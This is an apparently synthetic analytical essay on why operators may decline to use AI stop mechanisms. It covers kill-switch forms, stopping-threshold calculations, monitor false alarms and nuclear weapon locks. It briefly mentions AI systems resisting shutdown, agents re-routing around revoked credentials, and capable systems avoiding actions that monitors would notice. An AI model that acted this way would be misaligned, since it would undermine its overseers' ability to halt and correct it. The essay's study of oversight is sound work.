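# Why operators may refuse to shut down an AI system when stopping is costly to them

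## What a stop mechanism is and what counts as refusing to use it

A stop mechanism is any means of halting a running system, such as the red button beside an escalator or a legal order to withdraw an online service. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system and could stop it. Much of the debate about stopping artificial intelligence is about whether engineers can build a mechanism that works and where they should put it. But a working mechanism does nothing until someone uses it, and the operator may be the one who loses most by using it. For example, a company that withdraws a product loses its sales, and an official who halts a mission on a false alarm may lose a career.

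Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* reports comments from September 2026 by Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research institute RAND. Vermeer said that building a cutoff at a single site is "probably technically trivial", since someone only has to unplug a cable. Doing the same across the world would be close to impossible. But even where the switch is easy to build, he said, the incentives are "just not aligned to use a kill switch", because a shutdown has competitive and operational costs.

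### The forms a stop can take

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026) defines a kill switch as a way for an organisation to quickly shut down the processes it believes are contributing to an ongoing harm. An AI system can have such a switch at many levels, from the software down to the power supply, and someone other than the system's developer may control a given level.

The narrowest stop is ending one session, either by closing a conversation or by halting one run of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a browser or an email account). A provider can also act against a whole customer. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on AI systems already in use, the AI company Anthropic can limit how much an organisation may use its AI systems, or suspend or end its access, when the organisation breaks the usage policy.

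Revoking credentials takes away the passwords and digital keys that let an agent act on other services. The legal scholar Perez (2026) explains in *The Law of Stop* why this can work whatever the model produces. A model told to send an email only produces a request, and an ordinary program with access to the email account does the sending. If the account is closed, the program can't send the email. But it may retry, or reach the same service through a different tool.

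Withdrawing a model removes it for all users. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, as Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), an early plan for handling incidents with advanced models, lists three further measures under the heading of shutdown: disconnecting the power, destroying the model's data or hardware, and a moratorium that lasts until an independent review approves the model's return.

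Cutting computing power is the bluntest of these. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) rates it as relatively straightforward, as long as the system runs only in data centres. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each chip could instead need a fresh permission signal every minute and stop working without one. Engineers call this a fail-safe default, meaning that the loss of signal, power or permission brings the system to its safe state. An automatic trip also needs no human decision at the moment of danger, because it fires when a measured condition crosses a set limit.

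A halt can also be immediate or staged. On an escalator, a "glide stop" slows the steps gently, while the emergency button halts them at once and can make riders fall. In a chemical plant, the running process controls heat and pressure, so an abrupt halt can cause the release that staff wanted to prevent. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order. Halting an AI agent can also cause problems, because it leaves behind scheduled tasks and half-finished transactions, and a sudden power cut may corrupt the logs that investigators would need. Neither kind of halt recalls emails or payments that the agent has already sent.

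An operator who can only stop an AI system abruptly has a legitimate reason to hesitate. A staged halt removes that reason, but it takes time, which can make it hard to tell whether the operator is following the procedure or is reluctant to stop.

### Four situations that look alike from outside

When a harmful system keeps running, it's tempting to conclude that someone refused to stop it. That is only one of the possibilities.

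A system that was not stopped may have had no stop mechanism. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove under a white trailer that its cameras did not distinguish from a bright sky, and the driver died. Perez classes the case as a gap in technology because no automatic cutoff existed that could have recognised the hazard in time.

A system may also have a stop that nobody has the authority to use. Perez's example is COMPAS, a program that scored the risk of reoffending for American courts. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, but it had become part of the court process, and no institution was responsible for reviewing, suspending or withdrawing it.

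A stop can also fail when someone uses it. An operator may cut off one tool and the agent's program switches to another, or one company may shut down its part of a system while the rest keeps running elsewhere. This category also includes AI systems that resist their own shutdown, which is a different problem with its own literature.

In the remaining case, an available but unused stop, someone had both the means and the authority to stop the system and did not do so. Engineers can repair a missing or broken stop, and legislators can supply missing authority, but neither fix helps much when an operator already has both and prefers to keep the system running.

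Some cases are hard to classify. Perez coded 1,213 incidents of AI harm on a similar scale, which counts a stop as available if anyone, including a regulator or court, could have pressed a switch or invoked a legal power. The hardest cases were those in which a company could have switched off its own system but had no legal duty to do so. A coder can reasonably say either that the stop was available and unused or that there was no authority that could compel it. If the question is about the operator's willingness, though, it seems fairly clear that the stop was available, because a company needs nobody's permission to switch off its own product. The lack of a duty helps explain why the company could leave the stop unused with so few consequences. By the same reasoning, COMPAS is a less clear example than it looks, since a court that adopts a scoring program can presumably stop consulting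 it.

### Missed stops and false stops

Leaving a system running is the right decision if the system is in fact safe. Operators make a mistake if they fail to stop a dangerous system (a missed stop) or stop a safe one (a false stop).

Early on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. As Perez recounts, riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and McCluskey died ten days later. The riders had no revenue or mission to protect, so people can fail to use a stop mechanism even when they would lose almost nothing by using it.

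Making a stop button more prominent may help people use it in an emergency, but it also invites needless stops, which can injure people. Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise its escalator stop buttons because officials feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Boston's authority ran a publicity campaign after McCluskey's death, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July 2026, someone used the stop within about two minutes. The campaign was meant to produce quick responses like this, but one case doesn't prove that it worked.

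The same tradeoff appears wherever people must act on uncertain evidence. Suppose a company's monitoring raises 1,000 alarms a year, of which 20 concern a real danger. If the company halts a system only when the evidence is very strong, it might catch 12 of the 20 and also halt 30 harmless systems. If it acts on weaker evidence, it might catch 18 and halt 200 harmless ones. Missed stops have fallen from 8 to 2, and false stops have risen from 30 to 200. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. What the company has moved is its stopping threshold, the probability of serious harm above which a decision-maker prefers to stop. Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, the company needs better evidence, which is one reason why specialists who discuss kill switches keep returning to monitoring. (Designers of nuclear weapons face a relative of this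 problem, the always/never tradeoff, between a weapon that always works when ordered and one that never works otherwise.)

A missed stop may end in visible harm, but a false stop looks the same afterwards as one that prevented a disaster, because in both cases the system halts and nothing else happens. An operator who halts a system in time may therefore never be able to prove that the stop was necessary.

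### What stopping costs the operator

The most obvious cost of a shutdown is lost revenue. Customers build their own products on an AI model, and *Deployment Corrections* warns that a shutdown can break those products and send the customers to a competitor. The company also loses reputation.

The same framework also notes that suddenly withdrawing a system could cause deaths or serious economic damage in some industries that depend on it. The potential harm grows over time as more people come to rely on the system. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay within 16 hours of release, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica within three days, before many people depended on either one. Those examples therefore provide little evidence of what a company would do with a model that hospitals and banks had used for two years.

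Stopping an AI system may also make a mission fail, which matters most to operators who have a task to finish. A flight might not land on schedule, or an experiment might lose its data. A cautious company that halts its model can also fall behind a less cautious rival that doesn't. The cautious company then loses business, and the world may be no safer.

Blame for a false alarm falls on a person as often as on an organisation. London's railway byelaws, for example, make it an offence punishable by a fine to activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause". The rule has a sound purpose, but anyone unsure whether an emergency is real must also consider what happens if it isn't.

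Lastly, the halt itself can do damage, as in the chemical plant. In one of Perez's scenarios, a misaligned agent controls a country's energy supply and diverts power from the desalination plants. Halting the agent does not restore the plants, and people would be without drinking water for the days it takes to bring them back. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that has not become law, would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when setting rules for shutdown. The Secretary would also have to consider measures short of shutdown, such as moving an operation to a backup system.

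Some of these costs matter more morally than others. An operator who keeps a system running because patients depend on it has a better reason than one who does so to protect a quarter's sales. But outsiders will find it hard to tell the two apart, because the second operator can also claim that patients depend on the system.

### Refusal, delay, partial stops and early restarts

The simplest case is open refusal, in which the operator knows it could stop the system, and may have been asked or ordered to, but declines. An operator that objects to an order but complies has not refused. Anthropic, for example, disputed the grounds for the June 2026 directive, arguing that the security flaw behind it was narrow and already known, but still withdrew the models.

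In most recorded cases, however, the operator delays without openly refusing. They ask for another test or wait for a senior colleague while the system keeps running. Delay is hard to judge because waiting is sometimes correct. Nitzberg points out that people with an AI kill switch would have to decide when to use it, possibly before they had all the information. It helps to ask what the operator was waiting for. The wait may have been deliberation if a particular result was due soon and would have settled the matter. It was refusal if no possible result would have led the operator to stop the system.

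Public denial can delay action in the same way. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, a study of reported responses to AI incidents, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) argue that denial protects a company's reputation without addressing the hazard. They add that it withholds information regulators and courts need, which delays measures that would reduce the harm. This part of their argument comes from theories of safety and crisis communication; they did not measure the delay.

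A partial stop halts some of the activity and leaves the rest running. This is often good practice, and Feldgoise and colleagues advise policymakers to look for the least disruptive measure that will end the incident. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model then in development. It paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security controls, but development continued. If the danger lies in the part still running, a partial stop is convenient for the operator but leaves the main risk in place.

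An early restart ends a stop before anyone has established that its cause is gone. The costs that make operators reluctant to stop also push them to restart, and this pressure grows with each day of lost service. Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company frameworks and found none that settles who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. Although no statute required this sequence, Anthropic restored its two models in stages, with full release on 1 July 2026, after training a filter to block the evasion method the government had pointed to.

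Delay in particular leaves little trace, and each kind of evidence shows only part of it. Decision theory can show when an operator with given beliefs and costs would do better to carry on, but not how many operators are in that position. Nuclear archives record what officials argued at the time, though those arguments concerned weapons and took place under secrecy. Accident investigators can often reconstruct who knew what, minute by minute, but they are called in when something has gone wrong, so they seldom see stops that worked or that nobody needed. Counts of AI incidents have a similar bias, since a quiet and successful stop is less likely to reach the news. Popchanovska and colleagues, who represented each incident by a single media article, also caution that a reported response may be only an announcement. Experiments can isolate a cause, but rarely with a real fortune or war at stake.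 Companies' accounts of their own decisions come from the party with the most to protect. Legal texts establish who may or must stop a system, but not whether anyone would.

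## Theory: when continuing is the operator's better choice

An operator may leave a dangerous system running because it has misjudged the danger, or because it has judged the danger correctly and sees that it would lose more by stopping than it would gain. A short calculation shows when the second reason applies. The method comes from weather forecasting, where people decide whether a storm warning justifies stopping work.

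### The stopping threshold

Howard, Klockow-McClain and colleagues (2021), in *Firm Behavior in the Face of Severe Weather*, trace the rule to a 1952 paper by Thompson. Protecting a building costs the same whether or not the storm arrives, while an unprotected building suffers a loss only if the storm arrives. Protection is therefore cheaper on average when the probability of the storm exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss. In 1976 Murphy extended the rule to protection that prevents only some of the loss.

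The same rule applies to a stop mechanism. Let *p* be the probability that a system will do serious harm if it keeps running, *L* the loss from that harm, *C* the cost of stopping, and *e* the chance that a stop prevents the harm. *e* is often well below one because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, the dangerous process may extend beyond the system that operators switch off.

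A stop prevents an expected loss of *p* × *e* × *L*. It pays when this exceeds *C*, or in other words when

*p* > *C* / (*e* × *L*)

If *C* and *L* include everybody's costs, the right-hand side is society's stopping threshold. Suppose halting an AI service costs $50 million, the harm would cost $10 billion, and a stop has an 80% chance of preventing it. Society's threshold is then $50 million divided by $8 billion (80% of $10 billion), or 0.625%, so stopping is better for society even if there is a 99% chance that nothing is wrong.

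The operator doesn't bear everybody's costs. Let *b* be its share of the cost of stopping and *a* its share of the loss. It compares *a* × *p* × *e* × *L* with *b* × *C*, so its own threshold is

(*b* / *a*) × *C* / (*e* × *L*)

An operator who bears all of the cost of stopping but only 5% of the loss gains from stopping only if the probability of harm exceeds 12.5%, which is twenty times society's threshold of 0.625%. Between these two thresholds, society gains from a stop but the operator gains from continuing. If the probability of harm is 5%, for example, a stop that costs $50 million prevents an expected loss of $400 million, but the operator would have borne only $20 million of that loss.

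The operator in this example judges the danger correctly and agrees with everyone else about *p* and *L*, so more evidence won't persuade it to stop unless that evidence raises *p* above 12.5%.

Some reluctance would remain even if operators bore the whole loss. Howard and colleagues surveyed nearly 500 firms in and near the Dallas–Fort Worth area, whose own property was at risk. Only 19% said they would take the more active and expensive precautions if told there was a 25% chance of a tornado. The share rose to 51% at a 50% chance and 84% at a 100% chance. These were only answers to a questionnaire, but they aren't obviously foolish, because a tornado is small compared with the area under warning. Howard and colleagues put the chance that it would strike a given spot at about 1.5%.

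### Why the operator's share of the loss is small

A 5% share is plausible even if the courts are strict, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. If the company in the example is worth $500 million, it can pay at most 5% of a $10 billion loss.

Legal economists call such a company judgment-proof, meaning it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full. In Shavell's (2005) model of individuals, people whose assets cover the harm they might do take the right amount of care, while people with fewer assets take too little and engage in the harmful activity too often. Shavell adds that many of these conclusions should carry over to firms. Large firms can be judgment-proof too, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which also reports strong evidence of the effect from studies of environmental liability.

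Such a company can't be expected to correct the problem by buying insurance. *The judgment proof problem* (1986) gives the example of someone considering $100,000 of cover who would escape $70,000 of the liability if uninsured. 70% of the premium would pay for a loss they would never bear, so it may be rational for them to buy less cover or none.

Even a rich company bears little of the loss if nobody makes it pay. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models firms that choose how many AI agents to deploy and how much to spend on checking them. Its "priced liability wedge" is the degree to which unchecked risk affects a firm's profits. As the wedge approaches zero, firms cut their checking to the minimum and deploy agents that nobody monitors. The paper is about deployment, but the wedge plays much the same role as *a*, since a firm that won't pay to look for a danger has little reason to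 pay to stop one.

However, *a* isn't always small. Tay's offensive messages, for example, did much of their damage to Microsoft's reputation, so the company had its own reason to withdraw the chatbot quickly. A scandal can even harm a company more than it harms the public, which makes *a* greater than one. The formula therefore predicts that companies will stop a system that embarrasses them more quickly than one whose potential harm is enormous but falls on strangers.

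### What one alarm is worth

The operator's estimate of *p* often comes from a monitor. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of dangerous states and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe ones, and the system is in a dangerous state in 1 of every 10,000 checks. Suppose also that a dangerous state leads to the harm unless somebody intervenes. In a million checks, the monitor will catch 95 of the 100 dangerous states and raise false alarms in 9,999 of the 999,900 safe ones. So 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, and the probability of danger after a single alarm is about 0.94%.

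That is above society's threshold of 0.625% but far below the operator's 12.5%. Society would therefore want to shut the system down after one alarm, but the operator wouldn't, even though the monitor is good.

Over 99% of the stops that society wants would be false, but together the stops save more than they cost. For each dangerous state that the monitor catches, society pays $5.3 billion for about 106 stops and saves $8 billion on average.

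The operator will tend to learn the opposite from experience. Each time it ignores an alarm, it has a 99% chance of being right. If it ignores a hundred in a row, there is still a 39% chance that nothing bad will happen, and by then the staff may well regard the monitor as a nuisance.

A second alarm from a monitor whose errors were independent of the first monitor's would change the operator's mind, because it would raise the probability of danger to about 47%, well above 12.5%. This is a good reason to ask for confirmation before stopping an expensive system. But two monitors watching the same model may misread the same harmless behaviour, and then the second alarm adds much less evidence of danger. A monitor may also miss more than its designers think. Perez warns that a more capable system may avoid the actions that people would notice, so fewer alarms wouldn't show that the danger had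 fallen.

People's impatience with false alarms can also affect which warnings they get. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith apply the weather rule to Aesop's fable, in which the villagers stop responding after two or three false alarms. Each response costs six villagers an hour's work at $10 an hour, or $60 in total. A wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each costs them $600. They should therefore respond whenever the chance of a wolf exceeds 10%, even though up to 90% of their trips might be wasted.

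Roulston and Smith then let the villagers' response depend on how many false alarms they get. In the simplest version, where every forecast probability is equally common, the best policy is to warn only when the probability is above about 58%, however small the burden of responding. Britain's weather service used a similar figure, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather. Roulston and Smith say the real relationship between false alarms and compliance is poorly understood, so the match may be a coincidence. But the same logic would give a safety team whose managers ignore weak alarms a reason to report only the strong ones. The managers would then never see the 0.94% cases on which society wants them to act.

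### Waiting for a better test

So far the operator has had to choose between stopping now and never stopping. Usually it can also keep the system running while it waits for more information. Suppose a test will show whether the danger is real, and let *q* be the chance that a real danger becomes irreversible before the result arrives.

Waiting adds an expected loss of *p* × *q* × *e* × *L*, because it does damage only if the danger is real, the delay makes it irreversible, and a prompt stop would have prevented it. On the other side, an operator who stops now pays *C* for certain, while one who waits pays it only if the test reveals a real danger in time. The probability of that is *p* × (1 − *q*). Waiting is therefore better when

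*p* × *q* × *e* × *L* < *C* × (1 − *p* × (1 − *q*))

Suppose the costs are the same as before, the probability of danger is 2%, and a real danger has a 10% chance of becoming irreversible each hour. If no test were coming, society should stop at once, because 2% is more than three times its threshold for stopping. If a test is coming, whether society should stop depends on how long the test takes.

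| Time until the result | Chance that a real danger becomes irreversible | Expected loss from waiting | Expected saving from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% | $16 million | $49 million |
| 3 hours | 27% | $43 million | $49 million |
| 4 hours | 34% | $55 million | $49 million |
| 6 hours | 47% | $75 million | $49 million |

Waiting is right for a test that takes up to about three and a half hours, and wrong for a slower one.

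Tests can run late. An operator who expects the result within the hour is right to wait. If the result doesn't come, the same calculation justifies waiting another hour. That hour even appears to cost slightly less, at $14.4 million, because it may already be too late to prevent the harm. Stopping never looks justified in any single hour, but six hours of waiting cost more than stopping would have. The operator's mistake is its estimate of when the result will arrive. Each missed deadline is evidence that the next estimate is also too optimistic, and an operator who took that evidence seriously would eventually stop.

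Operators and society can also disagree about how long to wait for a test, even when both would stop the system if no test were coming. This happens at a 20% probability of danger, which is above even the operator's threshold. Waiting is then worthwhile for society for at most about 15 minutes. The operator, which bears 5% of the loss, does better to wait for up to eight hours, even if it sincerely accepts that a system this dangerous should be stopped.

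Researchers studying hurricanes have measured something like the value of waiting. Officials who order evacuations must weigh the risk to life against the cost of a false alarm, as Regnier explains in *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* (2008). Forecasts improve as the storm approaches. In *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, Regnier and Harr replaced the usual choice between protecting and not protecting with a choice between protecting and waiting. Their decision-maker chooses again every six hours, and preparation gets more expensive the longer it is left. In *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall* (2006), they applied the approach to Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas. Planning for better forecasts saved up to 8% compared with deciding each time as if no further forecast were coming, which is worthwhile but hardly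 justifies waiting in general.

Waiting is safer when an operator can stop the system quickly. Regnier (2020), in *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, studied decisions that officials must make two or three days before a storm. For some regions, every six hours cut from the time needed to prepare can reduce the false alarm rate by more than 10%. Likewise, an AI operator who can halt a system in minutes can safely wait longer for better evidence than one who needs a day to shut it down in stages.

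### Missing credit, rivals and growing dependence

In the model, a stop that prevents a disaster is a gain, but the person who ordered it may never be able to prove that it did. In the alarm example, an official who stops the system 106 times will catch one real danger on average, and colleagues may count all 106 stops as false. The official bears part of *C* each time and gets little or no credit for preventing a loss. The official's threshold for stopping may therefore be higher than the company's.

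Competition also raises the cost of stopping. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two firms racing to deploy a very capable AI. Whichever firm deploys first gains most from success, and a catastrophe harms both. The paper calculates how valuable the technology must be for a firm to prefer deploying first to following. The only costs that affect this threshold are the firm's investment and any penalty that falls on the deploying firm alone. The size of the shared catastrophe doesn't affect it, because a firm that expects its rival to run the same risk suffers the loss whether it deploys first or follows.

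A determined rival raises *C* and also lowers *e*, because one company stopping doesn't prevent a harm that the rival will cause anyway. If *e* falls from 80% to 40%, both stopping thresholds double, to 1.25% for society and 25% for the operator. Companies can use this as an excuse to continue, but the excuse is false when the danger comes from a fault in one company's system, because stopping that system prevents the harm whatever the rival does.

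The cost of stopping also tends to grow as people come to rely on a system. *Can't we just unplug it?* compares this with organisations that are "too big to fail", and adds that everyone who stands to lose from a shutdown has some reason to resist it. According to the essay, emotional dependence will matter perhaps as much as economic dependence, as people come to see AI systems as friends or partners. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes a possible end point called "slow capture", in which people lose, over several years, the skills and institutions they would need to manage without AI, and may become unable to decide collectively to shut it off.

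Suppose the cost of stopping in the example doubles every year. After three years it is $400 million, and society's threshold has risen from 0.625% to 5%. If the operator still bears the whole cost and 5% of the loss, its threshold has reached 100%. If the cost rose any further, the operator would keep the system running even if it were certain of the harm.

That example probably exaggerates the operator's stake, though, because much of the added cost would fall on customers such as hospitals and banks. If the operator's own cost stays at $50 million, its threshold stays at 12.5% while society's rises, reaching 12.5% when the total cost is $1 billion. Above that total, the operator would be too willing to stop, because it would ignore most of the damage that a shutdown does to others. Dependence can therefore be a good reason to keep a system running, but it can also lower the threshold by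 increasing *L*, since a system that more people rely on can usually do more harm.

Gruetzemacher concludes from the same point that preparing for a shutdown makes officials more likely to authorise one, because they are more willing to do so if they know that the damage will be manageable.

### Would anyone press the button?

Steve Newman's essay *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* combines several of these pressures to argue that nobody in control of a dangerous AI will want to shut it down. The OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 prompted the essay. Newman argues that the person who decides will often belong to the organisation that built the AI, and will have money, a career and friendships at stake. A shutdown would also impose definite losses on shareholders, staff and customers, while its benefit, an unknown reduction in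 an unknown risk, would be shared among everyone on Earth.

Newman also thinks people will find good reasons for each small delay until it is almost too late. In 2022 NASA left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad as a storm approached, because moving it indoors would have delayed the launch. Managers kept checking the forecast and persuading themselves that the winds would stay within limits. As in the problem of the late test, they could no longer move the rocket by the time the forecast clearly showed a hurricane developing.

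The formula takes the probability of harm as given, but part of the argument concerns how operators estimate it. Newman argues that the people in charge know the everyday reasons for keeping a system running well, whereas a reason to stop it will be new, confusing and easy to discount. If so, the interests that raise an operator's threshold for stopping also lower its estimate of the danger, and both effects make a shutdown less likely. Experiments on how people stick to a failing course can test this claim better than theory can.

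A commenter on the essay reached the opposite conclusion to Newman's. The board did dismiss Altman, and people supported it at first because they assumed he had done something bad. They turned against the board only when it became clear that there was "no actual reason". On this view, switching off an AI would work as long as the people doing it had a real reason and could explain it.

Newman's "no one" is too strong, since even the operator in the invented example would stop if the probability of disaster reached 13%. People do stop systems when the reason is clear, as somebody did in the second escalator accident near Boston, but pressing that button cost nothing, and a trapped person is about as clear a reason as anyone could have. The argument that people stop for clear reasons is weakest where operator and society disagree most. An engineer with a single alarm can only tell the managers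 that there is a 0.94% chance of disaster and that stopping will cost them $50 million. Society needs them to stop on that evidence, but few managers would call it a clear reason.

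## Nuclear archives: locks on weapons and the always/never tradeoff

Those managers are hypothetical, but declassified nuclear records show real officials arguing over a safeguard when some of them would bear the consequences if it failed. The safeguard was a coded lock that kept a nuclear weapon from working until someone entered the right number. Commanders feared that the number might never arrive during a war.

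### What each safeguard costs

Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they order their use and never to work otherwise. Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, analysed the tradeoff between these goals in his book *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) and then in an article, *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations*. Positive control is the ability to make sure that an authorised launch happens, and negative control is the ability to prevent any other launch.

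Narang (2019) explains in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* that the always/never tradeoff matters most when a unit loses contact with its leaders. Under assertive command, central leaders keep the means of enabling the weapons, so a unit that is cut off can't fire. Under delegative command, the unit already has those means and can fire even if the leaders are dead. It may still lack the authority to fire. For example, standing orders may forbid a submarine crew to fire without an instruction, even though the crew is physically able to.

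Every safeguard against unauthorised use adds a way for an authorised order to fail. If a weapon needs a code, destroying the headquarters that holds the code can make the weapon useless. If two officers must act together, the death of one prevents the other from launching. Storing warheads away from their missiles prevents a rogue crew from firing, but an enemy may bomb the store before anyone can assemble the weapons. Suppose an order depends on five such steps, and each works 98% of the time in a war. All five will work about 90% of the time, so about one valid order in ten will fail.

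Spare radios and hardened bunkers can make each step more reliable, but they cost money and nobody can test them fully before a war. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, said in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019) that the American system is supposed to enable authorised use and prevent all other use, and to do both even during a nuclear attack.

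### American weapons in allied hands

By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear warheads in Europe for its NATO allies to use in a war. American law required that the weapons stay in American possession until war broke out. Late that year, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases and found that the allies effectively held some of the weapons already. The committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, later told a closed hearing (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962) that the arrangement was "just a token custody". He worried about spies, saboteurs and a "Colonel's Revolt". Allied aircraft stood on runways with American bombs aboard, and he said military practice was turning legal possession into "an illegal fiction".

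Harold Agnew, a scientist advising the committee, suggested an electronic lock with a master control in American hands. The device became known as a permissive action link, or PAL.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, saw no need for changes. In a 1961 paper, they found the custody and security of the weapons satisfactory, according to a National Security Archive summary that OpEdNews reprinted. The paper alarmed John Pender of the State Department, who came away feeling that units in the field would use their weapons "when and how they see fit" without waiting for the President.

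According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending warheads for allied forces until plans for the locks were under way. The halt caused a problem because the United States had already sold its allies the aircraft and missiles meant to carry the warheads. In the *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962), Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, conceded that selling the equipment first was the wrong order, but said that the government had to honour its commitments. It would now add about 1,000 warheads to the roughly 500 already in place, and would send them before fitting the locks, even though the locks had top priority.

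The people who halted the shipments sincerely wanted locks on the weapons. After more than a year, they resumed the shipments although the weapons still had no locks, because continuing the halt seemed too damaging to the alliance.

### Kennedy's decision and the commanders' objection

Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, set out the choices in a memo of 29 May 1962, which accompanies the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). He listed four things a lock might do, in order of difficulty:

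- prevent a psychotic individual from firing a weapon
- meet the legal and political requirements of American control
- prevent American or allied units from firing without authority during a crisis or battle
- make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it

Wiesner thought the available hardware would probably stop an unstable individual and would deter unauthorised use by military units. A weapon that destroyed itself when someone tampered with the lock needed more research. His narrowest option covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. The widest, which Kennedy chose on 6 June, covered every weapon sent to NATO commands, including those for American forces, and cost about $23 million.

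Wiesner also answered the worry about reliability. The lock was simple, so it was unlikely to break the weapon. The weapon wouldn't fire without the number, but any headquarters that could send an order to fire could send the number too. In an emergency, officers could give the number in advance to the American custodian beside the weapon, which would make the weapon as ready as it was before the lock.

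That last option made the lock easier for the military to accept. It also meant that fitting a lock did little by itself to ensure control, because the strength of the control depended on who held the number that opened the lock.

General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, put the commanders' case to Holifield's committee in September. He was about to take command of NATO's forces in Europe, where he would have had to fight with whatever weapons the locks left usable. He accepted that a lock could be useful where foreign personnel might reach a weapon, but he opposed rushing locks onto weapons that were wholly in American hands. "We can be disarmed, in effect," he said, by a hurried device that could leave American troops with inoperative weapons if a nuclear explosion destroyed a headquarters or communications failed. Holifield, whose committee had asked for locks, agreed that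 weapons on American ships didn't need them.

The general's objection had a practical basis and was not necessarily an attempt to protect his freedom of action. The committee had found that one base relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris, so a lock that needed a number from Paris could have failed there in the first hour of a war. Lemnitzer told the committee that better links would be working within months. If poor communications were the real reason for the objection, it should have weakened as the links improved.

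### The forces that went without locks

American missile submarines provide a partial test. They went without PALs throughout the Cold War, and Narang notes that a crew could fire even after losing contact with the national leadership. The same is true of British Trident submarines today. (The US Navy has since added a coded control to its own submarines.)

One reason for leaving locks off submarine weapons was that a submarine at sea has no foreign soldiers near its weapons and is hard to capture. Another was the belief that a submarine might be impossible to reach in a war. Holland (1988), a retired rear admiral, called that belief false and said communications with missile submarines were as good as those with bombers and land-based missiles, and in many ways better. He was defending the submarines against their critics, so he had a reason to overstate how good their communications were.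 But if he was right, poor communications were no longer a good argument against locks by the late 1980s.

Opposition to the locks continued on other grounds. Around 1987, Jerry Miller, who had helped to defend the Navy's missile submarines in a 1961 war game, complained in The Submarine Review that supporters of the campaign for locks gave little credence to the "special trust and confidence" placed in officers. He also argued that if the locks made the Trident system much less reliable, planners would rely on it less for deterrence, which would be bad for peace and for "the Navy's role in the events of the future". Miller had no measurement of the effect on reliability and suggested that some young lieutenants work it out.

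He was unusually candid about what his service stood to lose. That potential loss helps explain why the Navy's supporters were ready to fight the locks before anyone had done the analysis, though the argument about reliability could still be right.

### The Minuteman zeros

Land-based missiles in the United States were also under American control, and officials were slow to decide on locks for them. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed the decision until a feasibility report was ready. Minuteman crews eventually had a panel for entering a code that unlocked the missile's launch system, not the warhead. The dispute is about which code was set on the panel.

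Bruce Blair served as a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, according to his National Park Service biography. In a 2004 essay, he alleged that the Air Force had set the missiles' launch code to eight zeros because it worried more about delays to a wartime launch than about an unauthorised one. When Congress asked whether this was true, the military replied that no crew had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

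Blair (2015) responded with the Air Force's manuals. Under the 1973 manual, crews were to keep the eight code switches at 00000000 in normal conditions. To unlock the missiles, they were to turn a separate switch, and the launch checklist had no step for dialling in another number. The 1978 checklist included that step. Blair also quotes the official 1977 history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles. According to the history, the command needed to end each launch centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from the centre.

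These documents support the most important part of Blair's claim, that before 1977 a crew could unlock its missiles without receiving a number from anyone outside. The crew still had to turn its launch keys, so the zeros didn't remove every safeguard. The denial might be defensible if the Air Force didn't count a default setting as a code, but it would still be badly misleading. The evidence about motive is weaker, because the manuals show what crews did, while the explanation of why they did it comes mainly from Blair.

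The reason for the change in 1977 is better documented. Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, which meant more frequent shifts, so it decided to let one officer sleep while the other kept watch. That relaxed the rule that two people must watch each other near nuclear weapons, so the command needed a stronger lock to compensate. Blair says crews had been sleeping on duty all along. An outside code had looked like an obstacle to launching, but now it helped the command cut costs. Crews still depend on outside codes, which the National Security Agency and Strategic Command provide, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*.

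### When fear of losing the arsenal loosens control

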